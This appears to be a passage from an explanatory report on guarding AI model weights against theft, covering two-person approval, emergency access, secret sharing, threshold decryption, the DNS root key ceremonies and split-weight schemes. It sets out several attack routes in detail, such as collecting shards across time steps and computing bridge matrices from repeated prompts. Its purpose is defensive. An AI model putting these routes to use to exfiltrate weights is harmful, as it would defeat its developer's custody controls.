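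Three years later, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General checked seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun after the leak. Its report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), concluded that the agency had carried out two of the seven effectively, two in part, and three ineffectively. Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was one of the two carried out in part. Most of the detail is redacted in the public version, but it does show that the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the rooms at three of the four sites they visited. Anyone who got into such a room alone could have reached the machines.

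The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the NSA had reported some measures as finished when they were only partly done, and blamed the lack of a strategy for carrying out the measures and judging when they were complete. The agency also couldn't document how many people held privileged access, the kind that system administrators have. It no longer had the spreadsheet containing the original figure. The NSA took privileged access away from some users and made them reapply, but the number of people with it then rose steadily.

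NSA officials replied that they had acted urgently to limit the danger after the leak, and that they considered their quick progress a good news story. The auditors accepted the urgency but kept their finding. Urgency doesn't explain why the problem persisted for years. In 2018, according to Nextgov, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency still had not properly applied the two-person rule to its data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same finding a year later, and Burgess, a former CIA officer, found it again in an inspector general's report from around 2021. The public reports don't establish whether anyone exploited the gap.

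Lack of staff may be part of the explanation. In a 2021 review of a different NSA process, the automated selection of surveillance sites, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* listed problems that included having too few people to perform two-person checks consistently.

An AI lab could likewise announce a two-person rule without knowing that it isn't fully in place. Asking managers isn't enough to find out, since the NSA's own completion reports were wrong. Auditors found the unlocked racks by going into the rooms and trying them. Similarly, a lab can have testers try to read the weights without approval, by every route on its list. It can also compare the storage system's record of every read of the weights with the approval system's record of every grant. If a read has no matching grant, somebody has found a way around the rule.

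### Emergency access

Something will eventually break while the approver is asleep or the approval service is down, so labs tend to want an emergency route, often called break-glass access, that lets one person in without approval. NIST provides for this in a separate control, AC-3(10), which allows named roles to override access controls under conditions the organisation defines in advance, with a record of each use. Its examples are a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical operations. NIST has become more cautious about exempting urgent actions from two-person approval. In an older version of AC-3(2), preserved in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, it told organisations not to require two-person approval when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response. It now tells them to consider the risk of requiring it in those cases.

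Few emergencies at an AI lab require anyone to copy the weights. If a model is doing harm, staff can stop it without reading its files, so a lab can let any one person on duty shut a model down and still require two people to release its weights. When a public-facing service crashes, its machines have to reload the weights, but software can do that without giving an engineer a copy.

If an engineer can override the approval rule in an emergency, a delay protects the weights better than an alarm alone. Copying them may take only minutes, so if access opens at once, a security team that arrives after half an hour is too late. If the software instead alerts five people immediately and waits an hour before opening access, any of the five can cancel the request, and a theft succeeds only if none of them responds in time. In a real emergency, the delay adds an hour to the outage. The lab can shorten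 it by letting someone on call confirm the request, but that person is then a second approver.

An insider who can crash the approval service could also do so and use the outage to justify an emergency override. The override therefore shouldn't depend on the same servers as the approval service, and the alert should go to people outside the team that runs them.

After an emergency override, someone outside the engineer's chain of command should compare what the engineer did with the reason they gave, and the lab should replace any emergency password they used. If staff use the emergency route every week, it has become the ordinary way in, and the two-person rule no longer applies in practice.

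### What happens after approval

Even if approvers check every request and nobody fakes or skips an approval, two-person approval controls only who gets access, not what that person does with the data afterwards. The researcher in the example had a real need for the weights, so an honest approver would say yes. After getting the files at noon, the researcher could copy them from the test machine to a private drive by one o'clock. When the pass expired at four, the software would wipe the test machine, but the copy on the private drive would remain.

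This changes one of the invented lab's figures. The table of routes gave an approved download a count of two, which is right only if an honest approver would refuse. A researcher with a good reason to ask can trick the approver, just as thieves can trick a technician, so the count is one. The two-person rule still makes theft harder for the many employees without such a reason, and it records who had access and when.

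NIST draws a similar distinction between two kinds of access control. Under discretionary control, a person who has received information may pass it on to anyone, while under mandatory control the system stops them from passing it to people without authorisation. NIST points out that both policies apply only within the system, so the organisation may need other means to enforce the restrictions once data has left it.

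A patient insider can also assemble a copy through requests that each look harmless. Thiergart and colleagues warn of a similar danger inside AI chips, where an attacker could combine individually authorised operations to extract data. If a researcher asks for a different tenth of the model each month, ten approvers could each agree to an amount that looks too small to matter. The approval system should therefore show each approver everything the requester has already received.

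The approver can also limit the damage by letting the researcher use the model without receiving its files. The researcher works in a session on a machine the lab controls, through software that has no command for exporting the model. A thief would then have to defeat that software or the network around it as well as get an approval.

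## Splitting the decryption key among several people

If a developer encrypts its stored files, which is called encryption at rest, and keeps the key elsewhere, a thief who steals a disk can't read the files on it. The developer then has to keep only a 32-byte key secret, rather than a terabyte of stored weights. A key that small fits inside one guarded device, and the developer can divide it among several people, but anyone who sees the whole key could copy it by taking a photograph.

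### Two layers of keys

Developers and cloud providers usually protect large files with two keys:

1. Software picks a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The software sends the data key to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. The module encrypts the data key with a master key that stays inside.
3. The software stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the readable one.
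4. When a machine needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to the module. If the machine has permission, the module returns the data key in readable form, and the machine decrypts the files itself.

These modules are too slow to process terabytes, so they handle only the data keys. This also makes the master key easy to replace, since the lab has to re-encrypt only 32 bytes, not the whole model.

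A sound hardware security module prevents anyone from copying out the master key, but authorized users can still use the key through the module. In the example lab, a key administrator can have the module decrypt any data key, so a storage administrator needed only one accomplice to restore a stolen backup. A lab can set the module to work only when several people present their credentials. The whole key is still inside the device, though, so anyone who defeats its tamper protection can get around this rule. The lab can instead split the key itself among several people.

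Cutting the key into pieces is a poor way to divide it. If four people each hold 64 bits of a 256-bit key, any three of them are missing only 64 bits, and a machine that tests a trillion keys a second could try every possibility in about seven months. If one holder loses a piece, the other three would have to run the same search to recover the key.

### Secret sharing

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method called secret sharing, which divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

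A small case with k = 2 and n = 3 shows how. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means replacing every result with its remainder after division by 17, so the only numbers are 0 to 16. The secret is 11. The dealer, meaning whoever makes the shares, picks a slope at random, here 4, and draws the line

f(x) = 11 + 4x (mod 17)

The secret is the line's height at x = 0. Each holder gets the height at another point:

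- Holder 1: 11 + 4 = 15, so the share is (1, 15).
- Holder 2: 11 + 8 = 19, which leaves 2, so the share is (2, 2).
- Holder 3: 11 + 12 = 23, which leaves 6, so the share is (3, 6).

Two points determine a line, so holders 1 and 3 can find the secret together. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the height changes by 6 − 15 = −9, which is the same as 8 modulo 17, so the slope is 8 / 2 = 4. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 15 − 4 = 11. The same calculation can be written as 10 × 15 + 8 × 6 = 198, which is 11 modulo 17. The multipliers 10 and 8 depend only on which two holders take part.

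From their own share, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through (1, 15). A secret of 0 would require a slope of 15, a secret of 5 would require a slope of 10, and a secret of 11 would require a slope of 4. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. The dealer chose among all 17 slopes at random, so every secret is still equally likely, and no amount of computing power changes that. The dealer must allow a slope of zero, because otherwise holder 1 could rule out 15 as the secret.

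To require three people, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Requiring more people takes a higher-degree polynomial. Real systems replace 17 with a number large enough to cover every possible key.

A holder who leaves the company may keep a copy of their share. The lab can deal new shares of the same secret on a different line, say 11 + 9x, which makes holder 3's new share 4. If the person who left combines their old share, 15, with the new 4, the formula gives 12 instead of the secret, 11. But two former holders can still combine their old shares, 15 and 6, and get 11. Before that many holders have left, the lab needs to replace the master key and track down the old encrypted copies.

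A holder can also spoil the result by submitting a false share. If holder 3 gives 7 instead of 6, the formula yields 2, and no one can tell from the sum who gave the false share. More elaborate versions let the holders check one another's shares.

### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

In the plain scheme, the holders rebuild the key on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the key and never need the holders again. Threshold decryption avoids this by having the holders decrypt jointly, without anyone assembling the key.

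Suppose the master key is the secret 11, shared as above. In one common kind of encryption, the software stores a number C beside each encrypted data key. The data key is hidden behind a mask, which is C raised to the power of the secret. Take C = 64 and multiply modulo 103, where the powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps, so that exponents follow the same arithmetic as the shares. Decryption then runs like this:

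1. The machine that needs the weights sends 64 to holders 1 and 3.
2. Holder 1 raises 64 to the power of 15, the first share, and gets 30. Holder 3 raises 64 to the power of 6 and gets 81.
3. The machine raises 30 to the power of 10 and 81 to the power of 8, using the multipliers from before. Each comes to 23.
4. It multiplies the two results: 23 × 23 = 529, which leaves 14.

Raising 64 directly to the power of 11 also gives 14, so the machine has the right mask even though nobody calculated the 11. With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 30 to holder 1's share in a few tries, but cryptographers believe that no ordinary computer could do so with numbers of realistic size.

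The machine learns one data key, so a thief who controls the machine can open the copy of the model encrypted with that key. To open a copy encrypted with a different data key, the thief has to go back to the holders, who can refuse. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, a 2026 design for shared key custody, also aims to make each approval valid for only one operation and each contribution traceable to a registered holder, both of which a lab would want.

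Joint decryption already works for some computations on real data. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a survival model for lymphoma fitted across several sites, none of which could decrypt alone. The sites also created the key jointly, so no dealer knew it. Every coefficient agreed with the unencrypted calculation to within two parts in a trillion. However, all the sites had to take part in each decryption, so any one of them could have stopped the work.

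### The internet's root key

The best-documented case of divided control over a key is the root key of the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Digital signatures protect the directory against forgery, and the chain of signatures starts from the root key. IANA, an arm of the non-profit ICANN, has kept this key in hardware security modules since 2010, now at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The root key signs data rather than decrypting it, but the problem of controlling who can use it is the same.

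IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets both kinds of rule, one for using the module and one for rebuilding the key that protects its backups. A presentation hosted by RIPE NCC (2020), the European internet registry, explains the locks around them.

| Who | What they hold | How many it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers, seven per site | A metal key to a deposit box, which contains a smart card that helps activate the module | Three |
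| Recovery key share holders, seven in all | One share each of the key that encrypts the backups | Five, in a recovery |
| Safe security controller | The means to open the safe that contains the module | One |
| Two designated staff, one of them the ceremony administrator | Entry to the secure room | Both |

The officers and holders of key shares can't work for ICANN, IANA's operating company or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by name and country, along with twelve backups. Publishing the list lets outsiders judge the holders, though a lab worried about hostile states would probably keep its own list secret.

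About four times a year, the officers travel to one of the sites to activate the module and sign the next three months of keys. They follow a published script while cameras stream the ceremony. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one keyholder describes checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags. The officers must stay while the module is active. IANA's policy sets the PIN on every smart card to 11223344, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the people in the room rather than the PIN. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA posted the script, the logs, footage from three cameras and a certificate for the destruction of two old modules.

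IANA (2026) reported its sixteenth consecutive root key audit without exceptions, covering the period ending in November 2025. Most recorded problems have come from people being unable to gain access.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a key ceremony, a safe in El Segundo wouldn't open. The combination appeared to be right, but the bolt didn't move (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). Drilling took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it triggered the lock's defences, and staff worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late.

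The next ceremony was due in April, when the pandemic had stopped most travel. IANA proposed using the officers' credentials without the officers present. On a mailing list for network operators, Myasoedov (2020) objected that this "will shatter confidence" in the model of outside keyholders. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that confidence shouldn't rest on the keyholders alone, since anyone could watch the proceedings and an outside firm audited them. Four of the seven officers each sent their credentials to a different ICANN employee in Los Angeles and took part by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that seven people were on site. The participants signed nine months of keys instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

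For that one ceremony, everybody physically able to use the root key worked for the same organisation. ICANN did this openly and with its board's approval, but its leaders could have given all of them an order. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) is a standing plan under which staff may drill open the deposit boxes, on film, if the officers can't come or send their keys in time. Staff had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned. So the rule of three outsiders holds only as long as staff choose to follow it or somebody would notice if they didn't.

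That is acceptable for the root key, because IANA can replace it if it discovers a theft. Davies wrote that the design is therefore mainly meant to prevent undetected access. Replacing the key is slow, though. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that a replacement generated in 2023 never entered service because the manufacturer's support for the modules that held it was ending. IANA moved to another vendor's modules and generated a new key in 2024. The switch to that key on 11 October 2026 went as planned, although some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

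A developer can't undo a theft of model weights by issuing new ones. A lab that copied the arrangements for protecting the root key would therefore need locks that hold until somebody arrives, because discovering the next morning that a box had been drilled open would be too late.

### Theft against lockout

Requiring more holders makes theft harder and lockout more likely. Suppose a lab has five holders and each is unavailable 10% of the time, through illness, travel or a lost card. Under a 3-of-5 rule, nobody can use the key when three or more are unavailable:

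10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That happens about 0.9% of the time. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a single absence causes a lockout, so the lockout rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

For theft, the earlier made-up figure will do, a 0.5% chance each year that any one holder is bad:

| Rule | Share of the time locked out | Yearly chance of enough bad holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 2.5% |
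| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 1 in 800,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 1 in 320 million |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 1 in 320 billion |

The last few numbers in the right-hand column are not believable, because they again assume that holders are compromised independently. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of something that compromises all five, then the last three rules all carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Going from three holders to five then reduces the risk by almost nothing and leaves the lab unable to use its key two days in five. A lab would do better to make the holders less alike, with different devices, managers and cities.

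Absences aren't independent either. By the same calculation, the root key's 3-of-7 rule would lock IANA out about 0.02% of the time, but in April 2020 the pandemic kept all the officers away at once. Dispersing keyholders around the world protects against collusion, but Davies called it "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from that kind of threat.

IANA requires three key holders for its quarterly ceremonies and five to rebuild the key that protects the backups. If each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, a 5-of-7 rule fails about 2.6% of the time, but this matters less because staff hope never to have to rebuild that key.

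A lab can also be locked out of its encrypted weights permanently if its modules fail and too few shares survive. The root key's share holders have to prove once a year that they still have their shares, and IANA has a recovery plan that starts when two of the seven shares are lost, leaving the minimum of five. For an AI lab, the danger is greatest for backups and archived models, because a model in daily use also exists in readable form on the machines that run it.

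### Weights in use

Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once a machine has decrypted them for use, the whole model is in its memory, and an administrator who can read that memory doesn't need the key. Thiergart and colleagues point out that data has to be unencrypted during computation, which makes the processing cores attractive targets for physical attack. Their draft would require tamper protection for the chips as well as the keys.

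In the invented lab, a 3-of-5 rule for the master key would change two of the five routes. Restoring a stolen backup would take four people instead of two, since the storage administrator would need three key holders. Stealing the disks would take five instead of three. The other routes would need as many people as before, because a researcher with an approved download or an engineer on an inference server gets the weights already decrypted, so the collusion threshold wouldn't rise.

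The lab couldn't close those routes by having the key holders approve every model load. If it ran 10,000 servers and each reloaded the model once a month, the holders would get more than 300 requests a day and would soon approve them without looking. So the modules have to release data keys to these servers automatically, and the protection then depends on which machines and programs can get the keys. Some hardware can restrict a key's release to approved code.

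People are better suited to rare operations, such as restoring a backup, moving a model to a new site or changing the module's rules. Their involvement matters most for rule changes, for the same reason that changes to the approval rule needed a second administrator.

Data keys also need protection. A thief might first copy the encrypted files, perhaps from a backup that nobody guards closely because it is unreadable. The thief then needs only the 32-byte data key, which may still be in the memory of a server running the model.

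### Keys held by several organisations

If outsiders hold part of the key, at least one holder does not take orders from the chief executive. A developer could split the key with its cloud provider and an outside trustee, such as a law firm or a non-profit set up for the purpose.

Under a simple 2-of-3 rule, the cloud provider and the trustee could decrypt the weights without the developer. The developer can prevent that by dividing the key in two stages. In the small example, it could write the secret 11 as 5 + 6, keep the 5 for itself, and give the 6 to both the cloud provider and the trustee. Those two together would still know only the 6. The developer could share the 5 among five of its employees under a 3-of-5 rule. Stealing the weights by way of the key would then take three employees and at least one outsider.

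Giving an outside organisation a share of the key adds less protection if it already has another way to get the model, as a cloud provider does if its staff can read the memory of the machines running it. A trustee with no other access is a better choice, but the developer then depends on the trustee being reachable at night, staying solvent and remaining on good terms with the developer. One government may also be able to compel all three organisations if they are in the same country.

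*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body, rather than a company, controls the decryption keys. Researchers could train and test a model on those chips, but nobody could use it elsewhere without a key from that body, which might need several parties to agree before releasing one. The paper presents the idea as a way to delay or control deployment, not as a full safeguard against losing control of an AI. Model locking would also give a great deal of power to whoever runs the body.

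*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), which its author calls work in progress, sketches a coalition of countries that would jointly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to the summary in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the weights would be encrypted and parts distributed to each founding member. Part of the aim is to keep any single country from controlling the result.

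If every founding member had to take part in decryption, any one of them could lock out the rest during a quarrel. The proposal already requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, and the same fraction would be a natural threshold for the key. But the United States would host half of the project's data centres, so it might be able to read much of what it needed directly from those machines.

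*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews proposals for related but simpler schemes, in which several parties would have to sign cryptographically before a large training run could start, and finds no prototype. The open questions it lists include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

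## Splitting the weights so that no holder has them all

A split decryption key doesn't protect a model that is already running, so a developer can split the weights across several machines. Each machine holds only part of the weights and passes its intermediate results to the next, so someone who takes over one machine gets only that part. This is a form of split custody, in which different people or organisations each hold only part of what is needed to use or copy the weights.

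### One block of layers per machine

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which mostly multiplies its input by matrices of weights. Text enters as lists of numbers, one per token, and each layer passes updated lists to the next. Large models already run across several chips because they don't fit on one. In pipeline sharding, a common way to divide them, each party holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes on only the stage's output. The weights in one stage make up a shard.

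Suppose a developer divides a model's 80 layers into eight stages of ten and has a different independent party run each stage. If the model has a trillion weights at one byte each, each stage holds 125 gigabytes of them. For every token, a stage passes on perhaps 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes at two bytes each. The party running stage 5 needs the numbers from stage 4 but not anyone else's weights. All eight parties would have to collude to assemble a copy.

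If a model's weights are split into eight equal shards, each with a different holder, seven holders working together could come close to having the whole model. Under secret sharing, people with too few shares learn nothing, but these seven would have seven eighths of the weights. They could keep those weights fixed and train a replacement for the missing block. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the ways to extract a model, and how well it works depends on how much training the replacement needs.

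### Collecting the shards one at a time

Plain sharding has a worse problem when the parties change over time. Pluralis Research, where Long and colleagues work, develops ways for many participants to train and run a model together over the internet. In such a network, someone with one computer can join, save the shard they receive, leave, and rejoin under a new name. The network may then give them a different shard. If they do this often enough, they end up with every shard.

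Similarly, the administrator of a single server inside a company can save each shard as it arrives if the scheduling software gives that server a new stage after each restart.

The chance of collecting the whole model depends on four numbers:

- p is the share of the network's computers that the attacker controls.
- R is the number of copies of each stage running at once.
- S is the number of stages.
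- T is the number of time steps, with computers assigned to stages at random in each one. (Here T has nothing to do with the collusion threshold.)

In one time step, each stage has R places to fill, and the attacker misses any given place with probability 1 − p. Over T steps, the attacker misses a particular stage every time with probability (1 − p)^(RT). The chance of getting all S stages at least once is therefore

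[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S ≈ (pRT)^S

If an attacker has 1% of the computers (p = 0.01) and each of the eight stages has four copies, then pRT = 1 after 25 steps, and the short formula on the right gives a theft probability of 1. That is too high, because the approximation works only when pRT is well below 1. The full formula gives 2.6%. After 250 steps, though, it gives 99.97%, so the attacker can almost certainly steal the whole model by waiting.

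Shards copied early in training soon go out of date because the weights change so much, which gives some protection. A finished model's weights stay the same, so an attacker can take as long as they like to collect them.

### Changing the weights without changing the model

In Unextractable Protocol Models, Long and colleagues propose changing the weights about every 30 seconds in a way that leaves the model's output the same.

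Consider the boundary between two neighbouring stages. The earlier stage finishes by multiplying its results, Z, by a weight matrix V. The later stage starts by multiplying what it receives by a weight matrix U. Together they compute ZVU. Multiplying by a matrix M and then by its inverse, M⁻¹, has no effect, so the pair can go in the middle:

ZVU = ZV(MM⁻¹)U = Z(VM)(M⁻¹U)

The brackets on the right show how to hide the pair inside the weights:

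1. The earlier stage generates a random invertible matrix M and its inverse, and sends them to the later stage.
2. The earlier stage replaces V with VM.
3. The later stage replaces U with M⁻¹U.
4. Both stages delete M and M⁻¹.

Ordinary numbers show what happens over several steps. Suppose V is 3 and U is 5, so the two stages together multiply by 15.

| Step | Random M | Earlier stage's weight | Later stage's weight | Product |
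|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 0.625 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 12 | 1.25 | 15 |

An attacker who held the earlier stage at step 1 and the later stage at step 3 has 6 and 1.25, which multiply to 7.5, so the parts don't fit. To make them fit, the attacker needs the product of the Ms in between, 4 × 0.5 = 2, which Long and colleagues call the bridge. The attacker saw the 0.5 at step 3 but not the 4, which both stages deleted at step 2. An attacker might be able to guess a single number, but in the larger model that Long and colleagues tested, each M is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of about 4.2 million numbers.

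Shards from consecutive steps fit together because an attacker who joins at step 2 receives that step's M and needs no other M. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before assigning them a stage.

The scheme works better on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because each transformer layer adds its input to its output through a path that skips the calculations in between. To keep this path working, each stage needs an extra matrix that undoes the change at its entrance and applies the one at its exit. A shard then has to match its neighbours on both sides, so the shards work together only if they all come from nearly the same moment.

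Three consecutive steps are close enough, since the attacker can convert the first and last to the middle one. In a window of three steps, the chance of getting a particular stage is about 3pR, and the chance of getting all of them is about (3pR)^S. There are T − 2 such windows, so the overall chance is about

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

For the attacker above, this is 23 × 0.12⁸, or about one in a million, and the full formula gives a slightly lower figure. The table applies the full formulas to the same attacker over longer periods, with one step every 30 seconds. The middle column is for networks without shortcuts, where only neighbouring pairs have to match.

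| Steps | Time | Plain sharding | Transforms, no shortcuts | Transforms, with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 minutes | 2.6% | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 250 | 2 hours | 99.97% | 75% | 1 in 145,000 |
| About 1 million | 1 year | Near 100% | Near 100% | 2.9% |

Even in the best column, the yearly chance of losing the model is 2.9%, and it rises steeply with the attacker's share of the network. An attacker with 2% of the computers instead of 1% would have a 99% chance of getting the whole model within a year. Using 16 stages instead of eight would cut that attacker's chance to about 1 in 45,000. All of these chances should be lower if the network keeps each computer on the stage it first receives, as Long and colleagues recommend.

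The number of copies of each stage, R, matters just as much. Long and colleagues say the protection is strong if R is small, but they also expect R to be anywhere from three to 100. With 100 copies of each of eight stages, the attacker with 1% of the computers has a 67% chance of getting everything within any three steps. A developer running a finished model could probably avoid this by giving each copy of the model its own transforms, so that shards from different copies didn't fit together. But each request would then depend on one particular chain of machines, and would fail if any of them did.

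### How well it worked in tests

Long and colleagues tested the transforms on two small language models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, with about 0.5 billion and 1.2 billion weights. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. When each weight was stored in 32 bits, perplexity changed by less than 0.01 after 10,000 transforms.

In the 16-bit formats that developers often use to run models, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. Long and colleagues fixed this by keeping a high-precision copy of each shard on disk, transforming that copy, and loading a rounded version onto the chip. However, this leaves a second copy of each shard to guard.

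With a transform every 30 seconds, latency rose by 3%, network traffic by 0.1% and memory use on the graphics chips by 10%. In training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to the memory. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, trained about as well as without transforms. Those runs used Muon as the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights). Adam, a more common optimiser, keeps running averages of squared values, which lose the plus and minus signs that the transforms need.

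To test whether a thief could repair mismatched parts, Long and colleagues joined layers of the 1.2-billion-weight model from different steps. The result had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. When they trained it further, getting perplexity down to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch, and getting to 17 took about 80%. The stolen parts would therefore save a thief about 20% to 40% of those tokens, which makes them useful but far less valuable than the complete model.

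That test probably favored the defender more than an ordinary deployment would. Long and colleagues treated every layer as its own stage, so every boundary between layers was broken. A model split into eight stages of ten layers would have only seven broken boundaries. A thief could keep the stolen weights fixed and train only the seven missing connections, which might take much less compute.

A thief may also be able to calculate the bridges without any training. In the example with ordinary numbers, suppose the value 10 reaches the boundary at steps 1 and 3. The thief sees 10 × 6 = 60 the first time and 10 × 12 = 120 the second, and dividing 120 by 60 gives the bridge, 2. The same method works for matrices if enough of the same text passes through at both steps. Long and colleagues acknowledge this attack and say it would take far fewer resources than training a model. They consider it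 impractical because the network sends inputs to different copies at random, so the thief is very unlikely to see the same input twice.

That is a good answer during training, when the attacker doesn't choose the text. It is weaker for a public service, where the attacker can also be a customer and send the same prompts repeatedly. Those prompts wouldn't be hard to recognise. Long and colleagues mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without stretching it, because they keep rounding errors small. These matrices preserve the length of each list of numbers and the angles between lists, so a repeated prompt would be recognisable from one step to the next. Changing the matrices more often wouldn't help, but refusing to run identical prompts or adding noise might.

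All of these experiments ran on a single machine that simulated the network. Nobody has yet shown how the scheme performs among real strangers with slow connections, or on a model of the size a state would want to steal.

### Inside one company

Unextractable Protocol Models depend on many independent participants, most of them honest, and no group that holds every stage at once. But an AI company usually has one infrastructure team with administrator access to all its machines. In the formulas, an administrator on that team has p = 1 and can copy every shard in the same step, so the collusion threshold is still one person. The administrator could also change the software to store each M instead of deleting it.

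Long and colleagues' network trains the model in pieces, so a complete copy never exists anywhere. A company that trained its model in the usual way and split it afterwards would have to destroy the complete original, along with every checkpoint and backup, for the split to offer much protection.

The company could keep some of the protection by dividing its staff the way it divides the model. If eight teams each ran one stage, with separate accounts and no common administrator, a thief would need someone from every team. The transforms would then stop an engineer from collecting the shards by moving from team to team. They would also make a stolen backup of one shard useless with shards taken on another day.

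They would hinder a thief who can reach every machine but has only a slow connection out. Copying a 125-gigabyte shard over a 10-gigabit link takes 100 seconds, which is longer than three steps, so shards sent out one after another wouldn't fit together. But a thief with enough access could freeze all eight machines, save the shards locally at the same moment, and send them later.

Different companies would be more independent holders than different teams. The traffic between stages, at 20 kilobytes per token, is small enough to send between companies, but distance would slow the model down because every token has to pass through all the stages in turn. If each of the eight hops took 10 milliseconds, each token would take at least 80 milliseconds, which limits a user to about 12 tokens a second before counting any computation.

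Splitting the weights also makes a model harder to inspect. Long and colleagues concede that their design hinders safety evaluations and could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together. A company that split a model across its own machines could still switch them off, but it would find the model's internals harder to study.

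### Keeping the essential part on a trusted machine

A developer with one trusted machine can divide the weights unequally. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) describe a Microsoft design for running models on cheaper or less secure hardware, such as a customer's laptop. A small but essential part of the weights stays on the trusted machine, and the rest goes to the outside machine, which does most of the computation. They assume the thief already has full control of the outside machine.

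The split uses a standard piece of mathematics called singular value decomposition. Any weight matrix W is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers (u) by one row (vᵀ) and scaling the result by a strength (σ):

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest, and their strength falls off quickly in many important layers of language models. The trusted machine keeps the first k patterns of selected layers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and k = 10, applying those patterns takes about 82,000 multiplications, roughly 0.5% of the 16.8 million needed for the whole matrix.

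Refael and colleagues tested the idea on three models with up to seven billion weights. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten patterns from a single layer raised perplexity from about 10 into the thousands.

The two machines still have to work together on every token, and that could give the secret away. If the outside machine saw the input and output of a split layer often enough, its owner could solve for the missing weights. SLIP prevents this by hiding the numbers behind random masks. Suppose a weight of 7 is split into 5 on the trusted machine and 2 outside, and the input is 3:

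1. Before any request arrives, the trusted machine picks a random mask, 10, and works out 2 × 10 = 20.
2. It adds the mask to the input and sends out 13.
3. The outside machine returns 2 × 13 = 26.
4. The trusted machine subtracts 20, which leaves 6, and adds its own part, 5 × 3 = 15. The total is 21, the same as 7 × 3.

The real protocol uses remainders, as secret sharing does, so that the masked number reveals nothing about the input. Each mask works only once.

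In step 1, the trusted machine has to do multiplications like 2 × 10 in advance for every mask, which is the same kind of work that the outside machine was supposed to take over. It also needs a copy of the outside part of each split layer. Refael and colleagues say that the trusted machine does only 1.5% of the operations, but that figure leaves out this preparation. It comes from a simulation of a simplified Llama 2 with a third of its layers split. In that simulation, an answer took about 150 milliseconds of computing on the outside machine, 71 milliseconds of data transfer, and less than one millisecond of computing on the trusted machine.

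A thief may already have the part of the model kept outside the trusted machine, so anyone who can read that machine can complete the model alone. SLIP reduces the amount of hardware that needs the strictest protection, but stealing the model takes only as many colluders as it takes to read the trusted machine.

It is less certain how much the outside part would help a thief by itself. Refael and colleagues trained the outside part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on a public dataset to see if it would recover. It stayed broken when 92% to 97.5% of the model was outside, but some other splits were easier to repair. A state with a large computing cluster could try much harder. The security proof doesn't answer this because it assumes a "safe" split, in which the outside part helps a thief no more than asking the model questions would. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) gives the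 protocol a firmer basis and adds checks against an outside machine that returns false results, but it still assumes a safe split.

More recent systems use the same kind of masking inside data centres. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with MOSAIC, which pairs a trusted chip with three untrusted ones and hides both the weights and the prompts from the untrusted chips. On a model with 72 billion weights, MOSAIC's trusted chip spent 43 milliseconds on each token, which limits a single conversation to about 23 tokens a second. MOSAIC also adds some noise to the results and doesn't check them. Maverick is faster, but it assumes that the weights are public.

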